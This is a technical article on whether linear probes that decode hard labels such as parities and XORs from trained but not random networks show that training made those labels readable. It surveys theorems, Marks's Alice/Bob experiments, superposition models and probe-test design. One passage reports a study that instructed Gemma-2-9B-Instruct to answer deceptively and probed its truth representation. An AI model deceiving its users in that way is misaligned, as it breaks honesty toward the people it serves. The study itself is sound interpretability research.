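SQ algorithms only roughly model network training, so results about them did not settle what networks can learn. In October, Barzilai proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class under every distribution. Each hidden unit receives the bits of one block and their negations. Training updates the hidden layer once, using only the signs of the gradients, then freezes it and trains the output weights by SGD.

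During the hidden-layer step, random noise in the biases makes each unit active on a different set of training examples. For a few units, this set is small and contains only examples where the block's AND is true, so every input that would make the AND false is off in all of them. The gradient step makes such a unit a counter of the inputs that are on in a new example but were off in all of the unit's training examples. The count is rarely high when the AND is true. When the count is low, several counters with different biases can be combined to determine whether the AND is true.

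Units of this kind are rare, so the network must be very wide. The total training time for an error of ε is at most

exp(O(m^(2/3) · log²(m/ε))).

To express the gap in terms of a time budget R, Barzilai sets m to about (log R)^(4/3). For large enough R, the network then learns the class within the budget, but the number of fixed features needed is at least

R^(Ω((log R)^(1/3))),

where Ω hides a positive constant. The exponent grows with R, so the number of features eventually exceeds every fixed power of the training time. Theorists call such a gap superpolynomial.

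The result shows a gap only at very large sizes. With all constants set to 1 and an error of 10%, 2^m overtakes the bound on training time only at about 300 million blocks. The true crossover could come earlier, since the training time may be well below its upper bound. The network is also somewhat specialised, because its structure reflects the blocks and its first step adds noise and discards the sizes of the gradients. Zhang and colleagues state the open problem for a fully connected network trained by SGD, so that exact version is still unresolved.

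### OR-of-AND labels for probes

As with parities, far fewer fixed features are enough for this class if the probe may make some errors, again by an argument with random polynomials. To compute the OR of n bits written as 0 or 1, the construction starts with the set of all the bits and repeatedly keeps a random half of them. Each resulting set gives a factor, 1 minus the sum of its bits, and the factors are multiplied together. If every bit is 0, the product is 1. If some bits are 1, there is a fair chance that one of the sets contains exactly one of them, which makes the product 0. Repeating this with new random sets and multiplying the results makes an error unlikely, and subtracting the final product from 1 gives the OR.

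Each repetition has degree about log n. The same method computes ANDs, because an AND is true exactly when none of its conditions fails. Combining the two represents the whole class by polynomials of degree order log³m at any fixed error rate, using at most exp(O(log⁴m)) different products of bits. These products can serve as the fixed features, so for large m, the number needed for 99% accuracy is much smaller than the bound on the network's training time. This is consistent with Karchmer and Malach's theorem, which also allows approximation. The weights may again be too large for ordinary probe training to find.

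An OR of ANDs can still be a good probe target at practical sizes. For example, an OR of ten ANDs, each over three bits from its own block of 100 balanced bits, is true on 74% of inputs. Linear functions of the bits explain 22% of the label's variance, products of two bits explain another 28%, and higher-degree terms explain the remaining 50%. On these 1,000 bits, a layer of 5,120 random features with independent Gaussian weights can represent the linear part, about 1% of the degree-2 part, and almost none of the rest. The expected R² of an untrained baseline is therefore at most about 22%.

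A network could find the 30 relevant bits much more easily than the bits of a parity, because each of the 30 has a correlation of 0.085 with the label. A few thousand examples are enough to detect this correlation. After finding these bits, the network would probably make much more of the label linearly readable than the 22% available at the start.

Labels of this form are also closer than parities to what interpretability researchers study. For example, a content filter might flag a message that contains a threat and names a person, or one that contains a home address and asks others to visit it. But the 22% ceiling applies only when the bits are balanced and independent. If threats are rare and usually name someone, the first condition is nearly the same as the single attribute "contains a threat", and an untrained baseline could do much better.

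## XORs of features in trained and scrambled language models

The counting bound doesn't apply directly to properties of a text, so only an experiment can show whether their XOR can be decoded from an untrained language model. In January 2024 the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks found that a linear probe could decode XORs of unrelated properties almost perfectly from LLaMA-2-13B, but not from a copy with shuffled weights. This is probably the closest existing test of the proposal to probe for functions that random features cannot efficiently represent. Later work suggests that some XORs of this kind can also be decoded from random networks.

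### Statements by Alice and Bob

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind guessed that neural networks commonly compute XORs of their features. Marks found this hard to believe and ran experiments to refute it, but the results supported Shah's guess.

The data were 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their 1,500 negations. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each text then had three attributes: whether it started with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks took the 5,120 activations of layer 14 at the final full stop, trained logistic-regression probes on 80% of the texts and tested them on the other 20%. The probes classified the XORs of these attributes with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

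The XOR of "contains 'not'" and "is true" depends only on whether the city is in the country named, which the model has to work out anyway to judge the statement. "Alice" XOR "not" has no comparable meaning, and Marks could see no reason for the model to compute it, so it is the more surprising result.

A linear probe needs surprisingly little to decode such an XOR. Let m(a, b) be the average activation vector over texts with attributes a and b, where + means present and − means absent. If the four combinations are equally common, some linear function of the activations correlates with the XOR whenever

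m(+, +) − m(−, +) ≠ m(+, −) − m(−, −).

The left side is the average shift in the activations from "Bob" to "Alice" among negated statements, and the right side is the corresponding shift among the other statements. A slight difference between the two shifts is enough, as long as the activations vary little in the direction of that difference.

In another experiment, Marks subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the statements without "not". A linear probe could no longer detect "not" but could still decode "Alice" XOR "not". This fits the formula, because the subtraction leaves both shifts unchanged. The XOR was also a much weaker signal than either attribute. "Not" appeared along the direction in which the activations varied most and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about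 the sixth.

XORs remained decodable when Marks moved the names to the end of the statements. They were also decodable from random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", where each of the two word choices was an attribute.

### The scrambled control

To test whether a network with random weights would do the same, Marks shuffled each of the model's weight matrices along its last dimension. This erases what the model learned but preserves many basic statistics of the weights. Probes could still decode "Alice" and "not", since a scrambled network gives a word the same embedding every time it appears, but they could no longer decode whether the statements were true. The probe for "Alice" XOR "not" did no better than the 75% accuracy that a threshold on the two separate attributes can reach, for example by answering yes if either is present.

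Training therefore made a large difference in this model. The counting bound doesn't explain why the scrambled copy failed, because three attributes have only three pairwise products, which 5,120 features could easily represent. The difference between the two shifts may have been too small compared with the variation among cities, or 2,400 training texts may have been too few to find it. A different random network or a larger dataset might have given a different result.

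Commenters also noticed that some probes on the scrambled network scored below 50%, which is roughly what a probe that finds nothing should score. This seems to have happened because of how Marks split a small, carefully balanced dataset. Suppose that five of ten statements about India are true, and that all five of these but only three of the false ones land in the training set. The probe then learns that statements about India tend to be true, but the two left for the test set are both false. A statement and its negation, which have opposite labels, could also be divided between the training and test sets. Both effects lower test accuracy, so the control may have understated how much a probe can extract from the scrambled network.

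Marks reran the probes on 10,000 inputs, mainly to check that accuracies far below 50% disappeared with more data. Each input was random text followed by a likely or unlikely next token, "true" or "false", and "banana" or "shed". Apparently on the scrambled network, a probe did badly even on whether the second-to-last word was "true". If a network doesn't carry an attribute to the probed position, a probe's failure on that attribute's XOR is uninformative. Marks thought a better test would need attributes that don't depend on single words but are still clearly decodable.

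The result on trained networks has also been hard to reproduce. One commenter tested an unnamed internal model on 100,000 Amazon reviews, each with the prefix "Alice" or "Bob". The two attributes were the name and the review's sentiment. Each could be decoded with at least 90% accuracy, but their XOR with only 75%, in the best layer. If a probe decodes the name perfectly and the sentiment with 90% accuracy, a threshold on the two gets 70% of the XORs right, with 90% accuracy for one name and 50% for the other. So 75% may be a little better than the separate attributes allow, but it is well below the 90% that a probe with access to the XOR would reach. The commenter called these results preliminary.

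Another group trained probes for XORs of unrelated attributes on Pythia-70m, an open language model with 70 million parameters and 512 activations per layer. The probes exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer, at training step 16,000. Trained language models therefore do not all represent such XORs in a way that probes can decode, at least at this size.

### Random layers and duplicated features

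Fabien Roger, another researcher in the discussion, tested random networks more directly. Roger fed vectors of random bits through ten random ReLU layers with skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. A probe could decode the XOR of two bits when the input consisted of many copies of a shorter vector, but not when each bit appeared only once.

The counting bound explains this. A unit that receives several copies of a bit adds their weights, so it behaves as if it had a single weight on that bit. Copying the bits therefore leaves fewer distinct products for the same number of units to cover. The table shows the effect for a layer with 512 units and 512 input coordinates.

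| Distinct bits | Copies of each | Pairs of distinct bits | Highest possible average R² for an XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 130,816 | 0.4% |
| 128 | 4 | 8,128 | 6.3% |
| 64 | 8 | 2,016 | 25% |
| 32 | 16 | 496 | no limit |

The ceiling disappears when there are about √(2N) or fewer distinct bits, where N is the number of units. For a layer as wide as LLaMA-2-13B's, that is about 100 bits.

Roger noted that features in transformers are often very redundant, though perhaps not enough for this effect. At least some of this redundancy comes from training, and scrambling the network removes it, so the scrambled control can't rule out that XORs arise from chance mixing of redundant learned features.

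### Why a model might compute XORs it doesn't need

One commenter suggested that XORs are a side effect of interference between features. For example, an attention head that carries information about both "Alice" and "not" must divide a limited amount of attention between them. If "not" is present, the head passes on less about "Alice", so "Alice" shifts the representation by a slightly different amount, which is the difference needed for a probe to detect the XOR. Neurons that respond to both features would have a similar effect, because the amount by which a feature changes a ReLU's output depends on what else is active. The commenter expected some interference in small models too, and a weak XOR signal, as Marks found.

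Marks leaned towards a related explanation, in which the probe combines many features that the model computes for other reasons. If attributes are written as 0 or 1,

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b),

so a probe that can read a, b and their AND can also read their XOR. A model has an obvious reason to compute some ANDs, such as the first name "Michael" with the last name "Jordan". It has no such reason for "Alice" and "not", but it might have many features that correlate weakly with their AND, and a probe could add these up. Marks found it surprising that this would give nearly perfect accuracy, but still thought it the most likely explanation.

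Other commenters argued that the computation is general-purpose. A model's early layers lack the information to determine which combinations of features the rest of the text will require, so the model may compute many of them and use only a few. One commenter compared this to reservoir computing, in which a simple readout is trained on a fixed network that produces many complicated functions of the input. The commenter predicted that the unused XORs would disappear as a model approached perfect prediction, or after pruning. Another commenter argued that training favours representations from which many tasks are linearly solvable. A scrambled network would then be a poor control, because nobody would expect it to have such general representations. The same commenter predicted that XORs would be harder to decode before layer 14.

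Shah thought that some XORs are directly useful and others incidental. For example, when a statement is followed by "yes" or "no", the correctness of the answer is an XOR of the answer and the truth of the statement. XORs with "not" could similarly help a model handle negation, so even "Alice" XOR "not" might arise because the model combines "not" with everything. Marks found this plausible, but offered "true" XOR "banana" as a clearer example of a useless XOR and guessed that Shah would call it incidental.

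Marks's control doesn't distinguish between learned interference, general-purpose computation and useful XORs as explanations, because scrambling destroys all three. It is evidence only against the idea that any network with similar weights would produce the same XORs.

### How salient are the XORs?

Marks worried that widespread XORs would make linear probes unreliable. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for attribute a on texts that all lack attribute b. On these texts a XOR b is the same as a, so the probe will use both features. On texts that have b, a XOR b is the opposite of a, so the two signals conflict.

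How much this matters depends on the size of the signals. Say that a moves the activations by ±p along one direction and the XOR moves them by ±q along another, with equal noise in both. A probe with a squared penalty gives the two directions weights proportional to p and q. Its output is then proportional to

- ±(p² + q²) when b is absent, as in training
- ±(p² − q²) when b is present.

If p = q, the probe drops to chance on the new texts. If q is half of p, the output keeps its sign and 60% of its size, so most answers remain correct. Shah made the same point in the discussion. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" transferred less well to negated ones.

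Shah also guessed that models represent many incidental XORs of two features but few of larger combinations, either because chance produces the larger ones less often or because they are less useful. A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairwise XORs but about 10³⁰ XORs of any number of features. Marks had been troubled by the larger number, but Forster's theorem implies that a layer of realistic width cannot make all of these XORs decodable without error.

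A rough calculation supports the guess for random units. A unit's response to the XOR of several attributes is roughly proportional to the product of its weights on them, each measured relative to the overall size of the unit's input. If each attribute accounts for 1% of the variance of that input, its relative weight is 0.1, so every additional attribute shrinks the signal by a factor of about ten. The number of combinations that have to share the same units also grows.

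### Computing many ANDs at once

Models of computation in superposition give a more exact account of incidental XORs. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, which works if only a few are active at a time. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked how many neurons it takes to compute the AND of every pair of m features when at most s of them are active. One neuron per pair is enough, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is the AND of two bits written as 0 or 1, but they proved that far fewer suffice when m is large.

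In their construction, each neuron receives a small random subset of the features and activates if at least two of them are on. To read the AND of two features, one averages the neurons that receive both. Other active features occasionally interfere, but averaging keeps the error small. For a fixed s and a maximum error of ε on every input, the number of neurons grows only like a power of log m, divided by ε².

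They also proved that one can read the AND of two features from a random layer with Gaussian hidden weights, zero biases, and on the order of 1/ε² neurons, up to logarithmic factors. The readout adds the activations of the neurons whose weights on the two features have the same sign and subtracts the activations of the others. If only one feature is on, the two groups cancel on average. If both are on, same-sign weights reinforce each other and opposite-sign weights partly cancel, so the difference is positive. If the two features are also readable, so is their XOR.

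This is consistent with the counting bound because the bound concerns R², and an AND of two rare features has very little variance. Suppose exactly two of 100 features are active at a time. Each AND is then true on one of 4,950 possible inputs and has a variance of about 0.0002. A readout with an error of 0.1 on every input classifies all of them correctly with a threshold of ½, but its squared error of 0.01 is about 50 times the variance, so its R² is negative. With m features, the error must be of order 1/m to make R² positive, which takes about m² neurons, as the counting bound requires.

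Roger's random networks failed on bits that were each on half the time, whereas this theorem covers inputs in which only a few features are on. A typical text probably has few active features compared with the number a model can represent, so a random layer might well make some XORs decodable. Marks's scrambled network didn't make them decodable, but the theorem applies directly to a single layer that receives the features, and in a scrambled transformer the features first have to reach the final token.

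The theorem also holds only for large m. Hänni and colleagues' construction with random subsets uses on the order of log⁸m/ε² neurons. With m = 100 features, log⁸m alone is about 200,000, which is 40 times the number of feature pairs.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the same task. They typically had 100 features, three of them active, and 1,000 hidden neurons to compute the 4,950 ANDs. The networks learned a different solution, in which every neuron contributes to every AND. Each neuron's weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest. The neurons therefore fall into four classes for any two features. Class A has the positive weight on both features, B1 only on the first, B2 only on the second, and C on neither. The table gives their outputs with a bias of 0.05, ignoring all other features.

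| Features on | A | B1 | B2 | C | AND = 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | XOR = (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The networks learned only ANDs, but a linear readout of the same neurons can compute any function of the two features, so XOR is a by-product, much as Marks suspected. Training the first layer wasn't essential. When Newgas froze it at random values, the readout weights followed a similar pattern, and the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor.

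A probe needs larger weights to read the XOR than to read one feature, partly because reading the XOR relies on class C, which contains only one neuron in 16. In the combinations Newgas gives, the weight vector for the XOR is about 3.5 times as long. A probe with a squared penalty on its weights therefore favours the single feature when both fit the training data. This is consistent with the weak XOR signal in LLaMA-2-13B and helps explain why probes often generalise despite such XORs. Newgas adds that a penalty on absolute weights can reverse this preference.

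Interference from other features limits how well this solution works. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error is of order s²/d for s active features and d neurons. With 5,120 neurons, the error is small only if far fewer than about 70 features are active at once. In the experiments with 100 features, training began to produce other solutions when ten or more were active. In some networks, the first layer stayed at its initial values and the solution relied entirely on the readout.

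### XORs of three or more attributes

The same neurons can in principle represent a three-way XOR, because three features divide the neurons into eight classes, and a combination of these classes can reproduce any function of the three features. But Newgas notes that the error grows quickly with the number of features, which fits Shah's expectation.

When the bits are at different positions in the text, the number of attention heads also limits which XORs a layer can compute. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a single layer needs k heads to compute the XOR of k bits, even if its other resources are unlimited, and that k heads are enough. This hardly restricts a model like LLaMA-2-13B, which has 40 heads in each of its 40 layers.

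One recent experiment appears to show that Pythia models don't make XORs linearly decodable at all. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) gave Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m sentences of the form "A is true. B is false. C is true." They trained a linear probe for each of the three truth values on the activations at the last token, and the probes were perfectly accurate at every layer tested. They then fitted polynomials of increasing degree to the three probe scores to predict combinations of the truth values.

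At all six layers tested in each model, computing XOR from the scores required a polynomial of degree 2, and computing 3-parity (the XOR of three features) required one of degree 3. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example is ranked above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. On 3-parity, linear functions of the scores had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.48, quadratic functions at most 0.68, and cubic functions at least 0.999.

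This doesn't contradict Marks, because a linear function of three scores uses only three directions in the activations. Pythia-160m has 768 dimensions and Pythia-410m has 1,024, so an XOR could still be linearly decodable along another direction. Each score carries little more than one bit, so XOR needs a product of two scores and the 3-parity a product of three. An untrained network would probably give the same result if the three bits were decodable from it. Lee and Kondor conclude that the required degree depends on the task and not on the layer, which is true for these scores but hasn't been shown for the whole hidden state.

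Their test of grammatical agreement has a similar limitation. Whether a subject and a verb agree in number is an XOR-like function of whether each is singular or plural. Linear functions of probe scores from the two words gave AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.76, compared with 0.90 to 0.96 for a probe that could multiply two linear functions of the scores. But the subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so the model never processed them together and could not have computed the XOR.

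One could test Shah's prediction directly by fitting linear probes for three-way XORs to all the activations of a trained model and to those of a scrambled copy. No such test seems to have been published as of December 2026.

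## Does decoding a hard label show that it was learned?

If a probe decodes a label that it could not decode from random features, training must have changed the network. Researchers usually want to draw the stronger conclusion that the network learned to represent the label. No published paper seems to give the full argument for this, so the steps below are a reconstruction.

1. The label is hard. As many random features as the layer has units cannot predict it well, on these inputs and by this measure of success.
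2. The untrained network's activations are random features of the kind that the hardness theorem covers.
3. The probe did not compute the label itself.
4. So training made the label readable.
5. If training made a label readable, the network learned to represent it.
6. So the network represents the label.

Experiments can largely check the first three steps. The fifth step is the weakest, because training can make a label decodable in several ways, and only some of them amount to learning that label.

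### Is the label hard for this layer?

Some labels clearly meet the first condition. In *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022), each 500-dimensional input combined patterns from a set of 100, and the label was the parity of five of them. A trained network reached 100% accuracy on new inputs, while random features and lazy training failed. There are 75 million ways to choose five patterns from 100, and averaged over the labels these choices define, a few hundred random features could represent almost none of the label. The inputs had a structure that helped the network find the five patterns, and without it the trained network did little better than guessing.

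Labels in text can look much harder to decode than they are. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the language model Pythia-6.9B on 2,000 short stories about two people. Each story names both people, then names the one who waited, and stops just before naming the one who receives a gift. The stories came in pairs that used the same words in a different order, so the words alone, without their order, did not reveal whether the recipient was the first or the second person named. A linear probe was still 92.8% accurate before the model had any training.

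The counting bound doesn't rule this out. The stories used 22 names, so there are only 484 ways to fill two places with names, fewer than the layer's 4,096 activations. Untrained probes also scored 86% to 89% at telling which of two numbers is larger, a task that only requires a probe to learn a value for each number's token.

Reporting accuracy instead of R² can also mislead. Suppose a probe can read a speaker's name from both the trained and the untrained network, but can read whether a statement is true only from the trained one. On the XOR of the two attributes, a threshold can then reach 75% in the trained network but only 50% in the untrained one. The XOR score rose because training made truth readable, even though the network never computed the XOR.

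### Does the theorem cover the untrained network?

The counting bound applies to any features chosen without seeing the label, including those from attention and convolution. But applying it to a particular label requires the random network to treat the relevant attributes symmetrically.

In a transformer with random token embeddings, this symmetry holds for individual words because their embeddings are drawn independently from the same distribution. It doesn't extend to properties of whole texts, such as truth. Researchers also like to probe for order, repetition and position, the properties an architecture is most likely to pass on without training.

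*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026), for example, used probes to predict whether one of an AI agent's tool calls depended on an earlier one. A probe on the language model Qwen3-32B with random weights reached an AUROC of 0.755, where 0.5 is chance. Five numbers describing the positions of the two calls gave 0.792 without any network. The random network's activations at layer 0 gave only 0.533, so the signal came from the position encoding, which acts inside the attention layers.

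*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) presents the hardest case for this step. Zhong and Andreas froze the internal layers of two-layer transformers with a width of 1,024 at their random initial values, and trained only the input embeddings and the output weights. These networks solved four algorithmic tasks perfectly, with fewer than 700,000 trained weights and 25 million random ones. Training only the output weights, which is equivalent to fitting a linear probe on the last layer, gave very different results.

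| Task | Only output weights trained | Embeddings and output weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers modulo 199 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Finding the value paired with a given marker | 17.7% | 100% |
| Adding two 10-digit numbers | 27.3% | 100% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 92.3% | 100% |

Modular addition behaves as the theory predicts. Renaming the 199 numbers leaves the distribution of the random embeddings unchanged, so the symmetry argument for parities also applies here. A label such as "the sum is 57" lies almost entirely in a 19,502-dimensional space of symmetric functions of two different numbers that neither number predicts alone. The expected R² from 1,024 random features is therefore at most about 6%. The measured accuracy of 0.4% is no better than guessing among 199 answers.

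Balanced parentheses, by contrast, would be a poor label because an untrained network already gets most cases right, even though the task sounds algorithmic. Zhong and Andreas fully trained a simplified transformer that replaces attention with a running sum, and it reached 97.3% accuracy, so counting probably explains most of the untrained network's success.

The perfect scores don't contradict the theorems, because the features are no longer fixed once the embeddings are trained on the task. For modular addition, training arranged the numbers in circles within a few directions of the embedding space, where the random layers already computed something close to the sum. Zhong and Andreas call this subspace selection. It worked less well for memorisation: a random transformer of width 128 stored 5% of a set of arbitrary associations, compared with 80% for a fully trained one.

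A probe on these networks' internal layers, though, would presumably fail at modular addition before training and succeed afterwards, even though the weights in those layers never changed. A baseline that keeps a model's trained embeddings and randomises everything else is therefore not an untrained baseline.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) goes further, proving that a fully random transformer can reproduce a kernel estimator without training any part of it, given a suitably constructed prompt. A kernel estimator predicts a value by averaging the values of similar examples, and attention also takes an average weighted by similarity. Ordinary text is unlikely to work as such a prompt, but inputs that contain worked examples of the label might, so a label decoded from those inputs may not have been learned in training.

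### How much of the work does the probe do?

A linear probe can't compute an XOR from two readable attributes, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes for the test. A probe with its own hidden layer could compute the XOR itself wherever both attributes are readable. If training made one attribute readable, such a probe would succeed on the trained network and fail on the untrained one, even if the network didn't compute the XOR.

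Linear probes can memorise their training examples. In Zhong and Andreas's modular addition task, training only the output weights gave 47.9% accuracy on the training examples and 0.4% on the rest.

Held-out inputs solve this problem only if they differ enough from the training inputs. He et al. therefore kept most prompts that shared a noun, a pair of names or a pair of numbers on the same side of the split. Otherwise the probe could learn facts about particular words and appear to generalise.

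Another common check is to shuffle the labels and see whether the probe's score drops. This detects memorisation, but it doesn't show that the network learned anything. The probe on the untrained Qwen3-32B passed such a check, scoring 0.159 higher than it did with shuffled labels, because the position encoding carries information about tool calls.

Even a linear probe contributes information, because its training examples determine which function it reads. There are about 3.9 million parities of 4 bits chosen from 100, so picking one takes about 22 bits of information. If a layer made many of these parities readable, the probe's labels would provide the information needed to pick one, and the network would provide the products. The comparison with an untrained network is still fair as long as both probes have the same number of features, the same examples and a well-tuned penalty on their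 weights. If the first three steps hold, it's reasonable to conclude that training made the label readable.

### From readable to learned

The counting bound gives the next step some support, because it applies to any features chosen without seeing the label, including those of a trained network, as long as the label was chosen independently of the training.

Suppose a researcher trains a network on inputs of 100 balanced, independent bits and then picks a 4-parity of those bits at random. If the probed layer has 5,120 units, the chance that a probe can reach an R² of ½ or more on that parity is at most 0.26%, however the network was trained. So if a researcher names a parity in advance and the probe succeeds, training very probably favoured that parity or something closely related to it. This reasoning fails if the researcher tries thousands of parities and reports the one that worked.

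Decoding a label also does not show that it was learned when the label belongs to a small class, such as the XORs of three attributes that Marks describes in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. The layer could represent all of them, so decoding them gives little evidence about which ones training favoured.

Even with a large class, "closely related" covers many functions. If a network learns the AND of four particular bits out of 100, for example, many of its units may come to depend on those four bits, with different weights and biases. The bits have only 16 combinations, so 16 sufficiently varied units let a probe compute any function of them, including their parity. The probe would then succeed on a hard label that was never part of the task. Its success would show that training singled out the four bits, but not that the network learned their parity.

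It helps to separate four claims that people make when they call a label "learned".

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Changed by training | A probe reads the label better from the trained network than from an untrained one. |
| Computed as a by-product | The network computes other things, and some combination of them gives the label. |
| Computed for a purpose | Training favoured the computation because the label helped to reduce the loss. |
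| Used by the model | The network's later computation depends on how this layer represents the label. |

If "learned to represent" means only "changed by training", step 5 is true by definition, but the conclusion adds nothing to step 4. If it means that the network computes the label for a purpose or uses it, the conclusion is interesting but needs more evidence than a probe can give.

Marks's scrambled control supports the claim that training changed how readable the XOR of "Alice" and "not" is. But the XOR may well be a by-product, like those in the networks that Newgas trained to compute only ANDs.

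Ordinary linguistic labels raise the same problem. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that a probe may predict a word's grammatical category because the network represents which word it is, and most words nearly always belong to one category. In that case, the network need not represent grammatical category separately.

A readable label can also go unused for a time. He and colleagues gave Pythia-1B the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" after 1,000 training steps, and the model preferred "is" to "are" as the next word. When they applied the finished model's output weights to the same activations, the preference switched to "are". In both Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B, probes could read whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's output reflected it. Training had made the information available, but the output weights did not yet use it correctly.

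A probe for a hard label could succeed even if the signal is too faint for the network to use in further computation. Hänni and colleagues prove that even when a linear boundary perfectly separates the positive and negative cases of each of two labels, a further layer of ReLU units may be unable to make their AND linearly readable, because the gap between positive and negative cases can be arbitrarily small. They therefore use a stricter definition, under which a readout must come within a fixed error of 0 or 1 on every input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that such errors can accumulate over several layers, and describes constructions that add extra layers to correct them.

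### Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by changing its activations and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran this test on the representation of truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and gave it factual statements to mark as true or false. One direction in the activations of layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

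They then used a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked these features once by alignment with the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Finally, they removed sets of features from the activations and counted how often the answer flipped.

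| What the researchers removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Features near the top of both rankings | 13% to 27% |
| As many features ranked high only for the probe | 6% |
| As many random features | 1% |
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| The 16 features that contributed most to the probe's output | 17.6% |

The first three rows suggest that much of what the probe reads has little effect on behaviour. Removing the features that ranked high only for the probe shifted the probe's output about five times as much as removing the shared features did, but flipped far fewer answers.

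The last two rows show that the probe found something the model uses. Removing the whole direction clearly affected the answers, and so did removing the features that contributed most to the probe's output. Unlike ranking by contribution, ranking by alignment doesn't account for how strongly each feature is active, so it can give a high rank to features that are almost never active. Tiwari and colleagues therefore conclude only that the geometry of the probe's weights doesn't identify the features that matter.

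The headline figures also overstate the contrast between the first two rows. The 27% came from removing 54 features, and the 13% from removing 16. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Removing the shared features should flip somewhat more answers anyway, because the researchers chose them partly by how sensitive the model was to them. But sensitivity alone doesn't explain their effect, because removing the 16 features to which the answer was most sensitive flipped only 5.4%.

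The study covers one model and mainly one layer, and no theorem shows that truth is a hard label. But the study does show that a probe can read a label accurately from a direction that has only a limited effect on the model's answers. The probe's direction separated true and false statements almost perfectly, but removing it left about 82% of the answers unchanged. The model may represent truth in other directions too, or its answers may depend largely on something else.

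Which features a probe uses also depends on how it is fitted. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes with different penalties on the size of the weights. All the probes were at least 98% accurate on the training data, but the one with the strongest penalty shared only about 4 of its top 30 features with the unpenalised one. A successful probe shows that there is at least one way to read out the label, and there are usually many.

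### When the probe fails

A network may have learned something even when a probe fails to decode a hard label. A well-known example is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on the moves of Othello games. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes reached only 62% to 75% accuracy when predicting whether a stone was black or white, but 99% when predicting whether it belonged to the player about to move.

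A stone's colour is the XOR of whose turn it is and whether the stone belongs to the player to move. The mover's stones are black on black's turn and white on white's. The network had learned the state of the board almost perfectly, but it represented each stone as the mover's or the opponent's, which suits a model predicting the next move. If researchers had probed only for colour, the harder of the two labels, they might have concluded that the network had learned the board poorly.

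Linear probes can also miss information that a network represents nonlinearly. Lee and colleagues list several examples, including days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged in a spiral.

A more serious limitation is that most labels of interest are probably not hard. Probes could largely read drug-likeness, the recipient of a gift and the larger of two numbers from untrained networks. Training can still teach a network something about such labels. For example, Pythia-6.9B had to learn to name the recipient, even though a probe could identify that person before training. A test restricted to hard labels would leave out such cases.

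For an easy label, it may be more useful to measure how much of the representation the label accounts for. Shen and colleagues do this by reversing the probe. They predict the activations from a set of labels and measure how much worse the prediction becomes when one label is removed. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. They note that one cannot tell from these scores which of the two contributes more to the activations, because a label can be easy to decode while accounting for very little of the variance.

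## Designing a probe test around a hard label

When a probe reads a hard label from a trained network, one way to measure what training contributed is to find out how much wider a random network would have to be to do as well. Researchers who control the inputs can measure this in five steps:

1. Choose d attributes that are balanced and independent, and check that a linear probe can read each one from both the trained and the untrained network.
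2. Multiply attributes together to build labels of degree 1, 2, 3 and 4. Include a label that training had a reason to favour, and many others picked at random.
3. Fit the same kind of probe to the trained network, several untrained copies and several scrambled copies.
4. Widen the random network until its probe matches the trained one.
5. Report the ratio of the two widths, and the ratio of the numbers of labelled examples the probes need.

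No published study seems to have done all of this. Kutluozen and colleagues list the comparison at increasing widths as future work.

### A worked example

Ganguli and Constantinescu's network learned the 4-parity of 30 balanced bits so well that a linear probe on its 512 hidden units would have an R² of nearly 1. The table shows what to expect from the same layer before training, if it has Gaussian weights and zero biases.

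| Degree | Number of labels | Highest possible average R² | Estimated R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | no limit | 99% |
| 2 | 435 | no limit | 74% |
| 3 | 4,060 | 12.6% | 0% |
| 4 | 27,405 | 1.9% | 0.4% |

The third column is the counting bound. The estimates use a standard approximation for random features, in which the R² on a parity is roughly λ/(λ + κ). To compute λ, we average the product of a unit and the parity over inputs, square the result, and average that square over random units. We choose the constant κ so that the R² values of all the parities add up to 512, the number of units. The estimate for the 3-parity is zero because ReLU units with zero biases have no degree-3 part.

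The scores at degrees 1 and 2 show that the untrained network carries the bits to the probed layer, so missing bits cannot explain its failure at degree 4.

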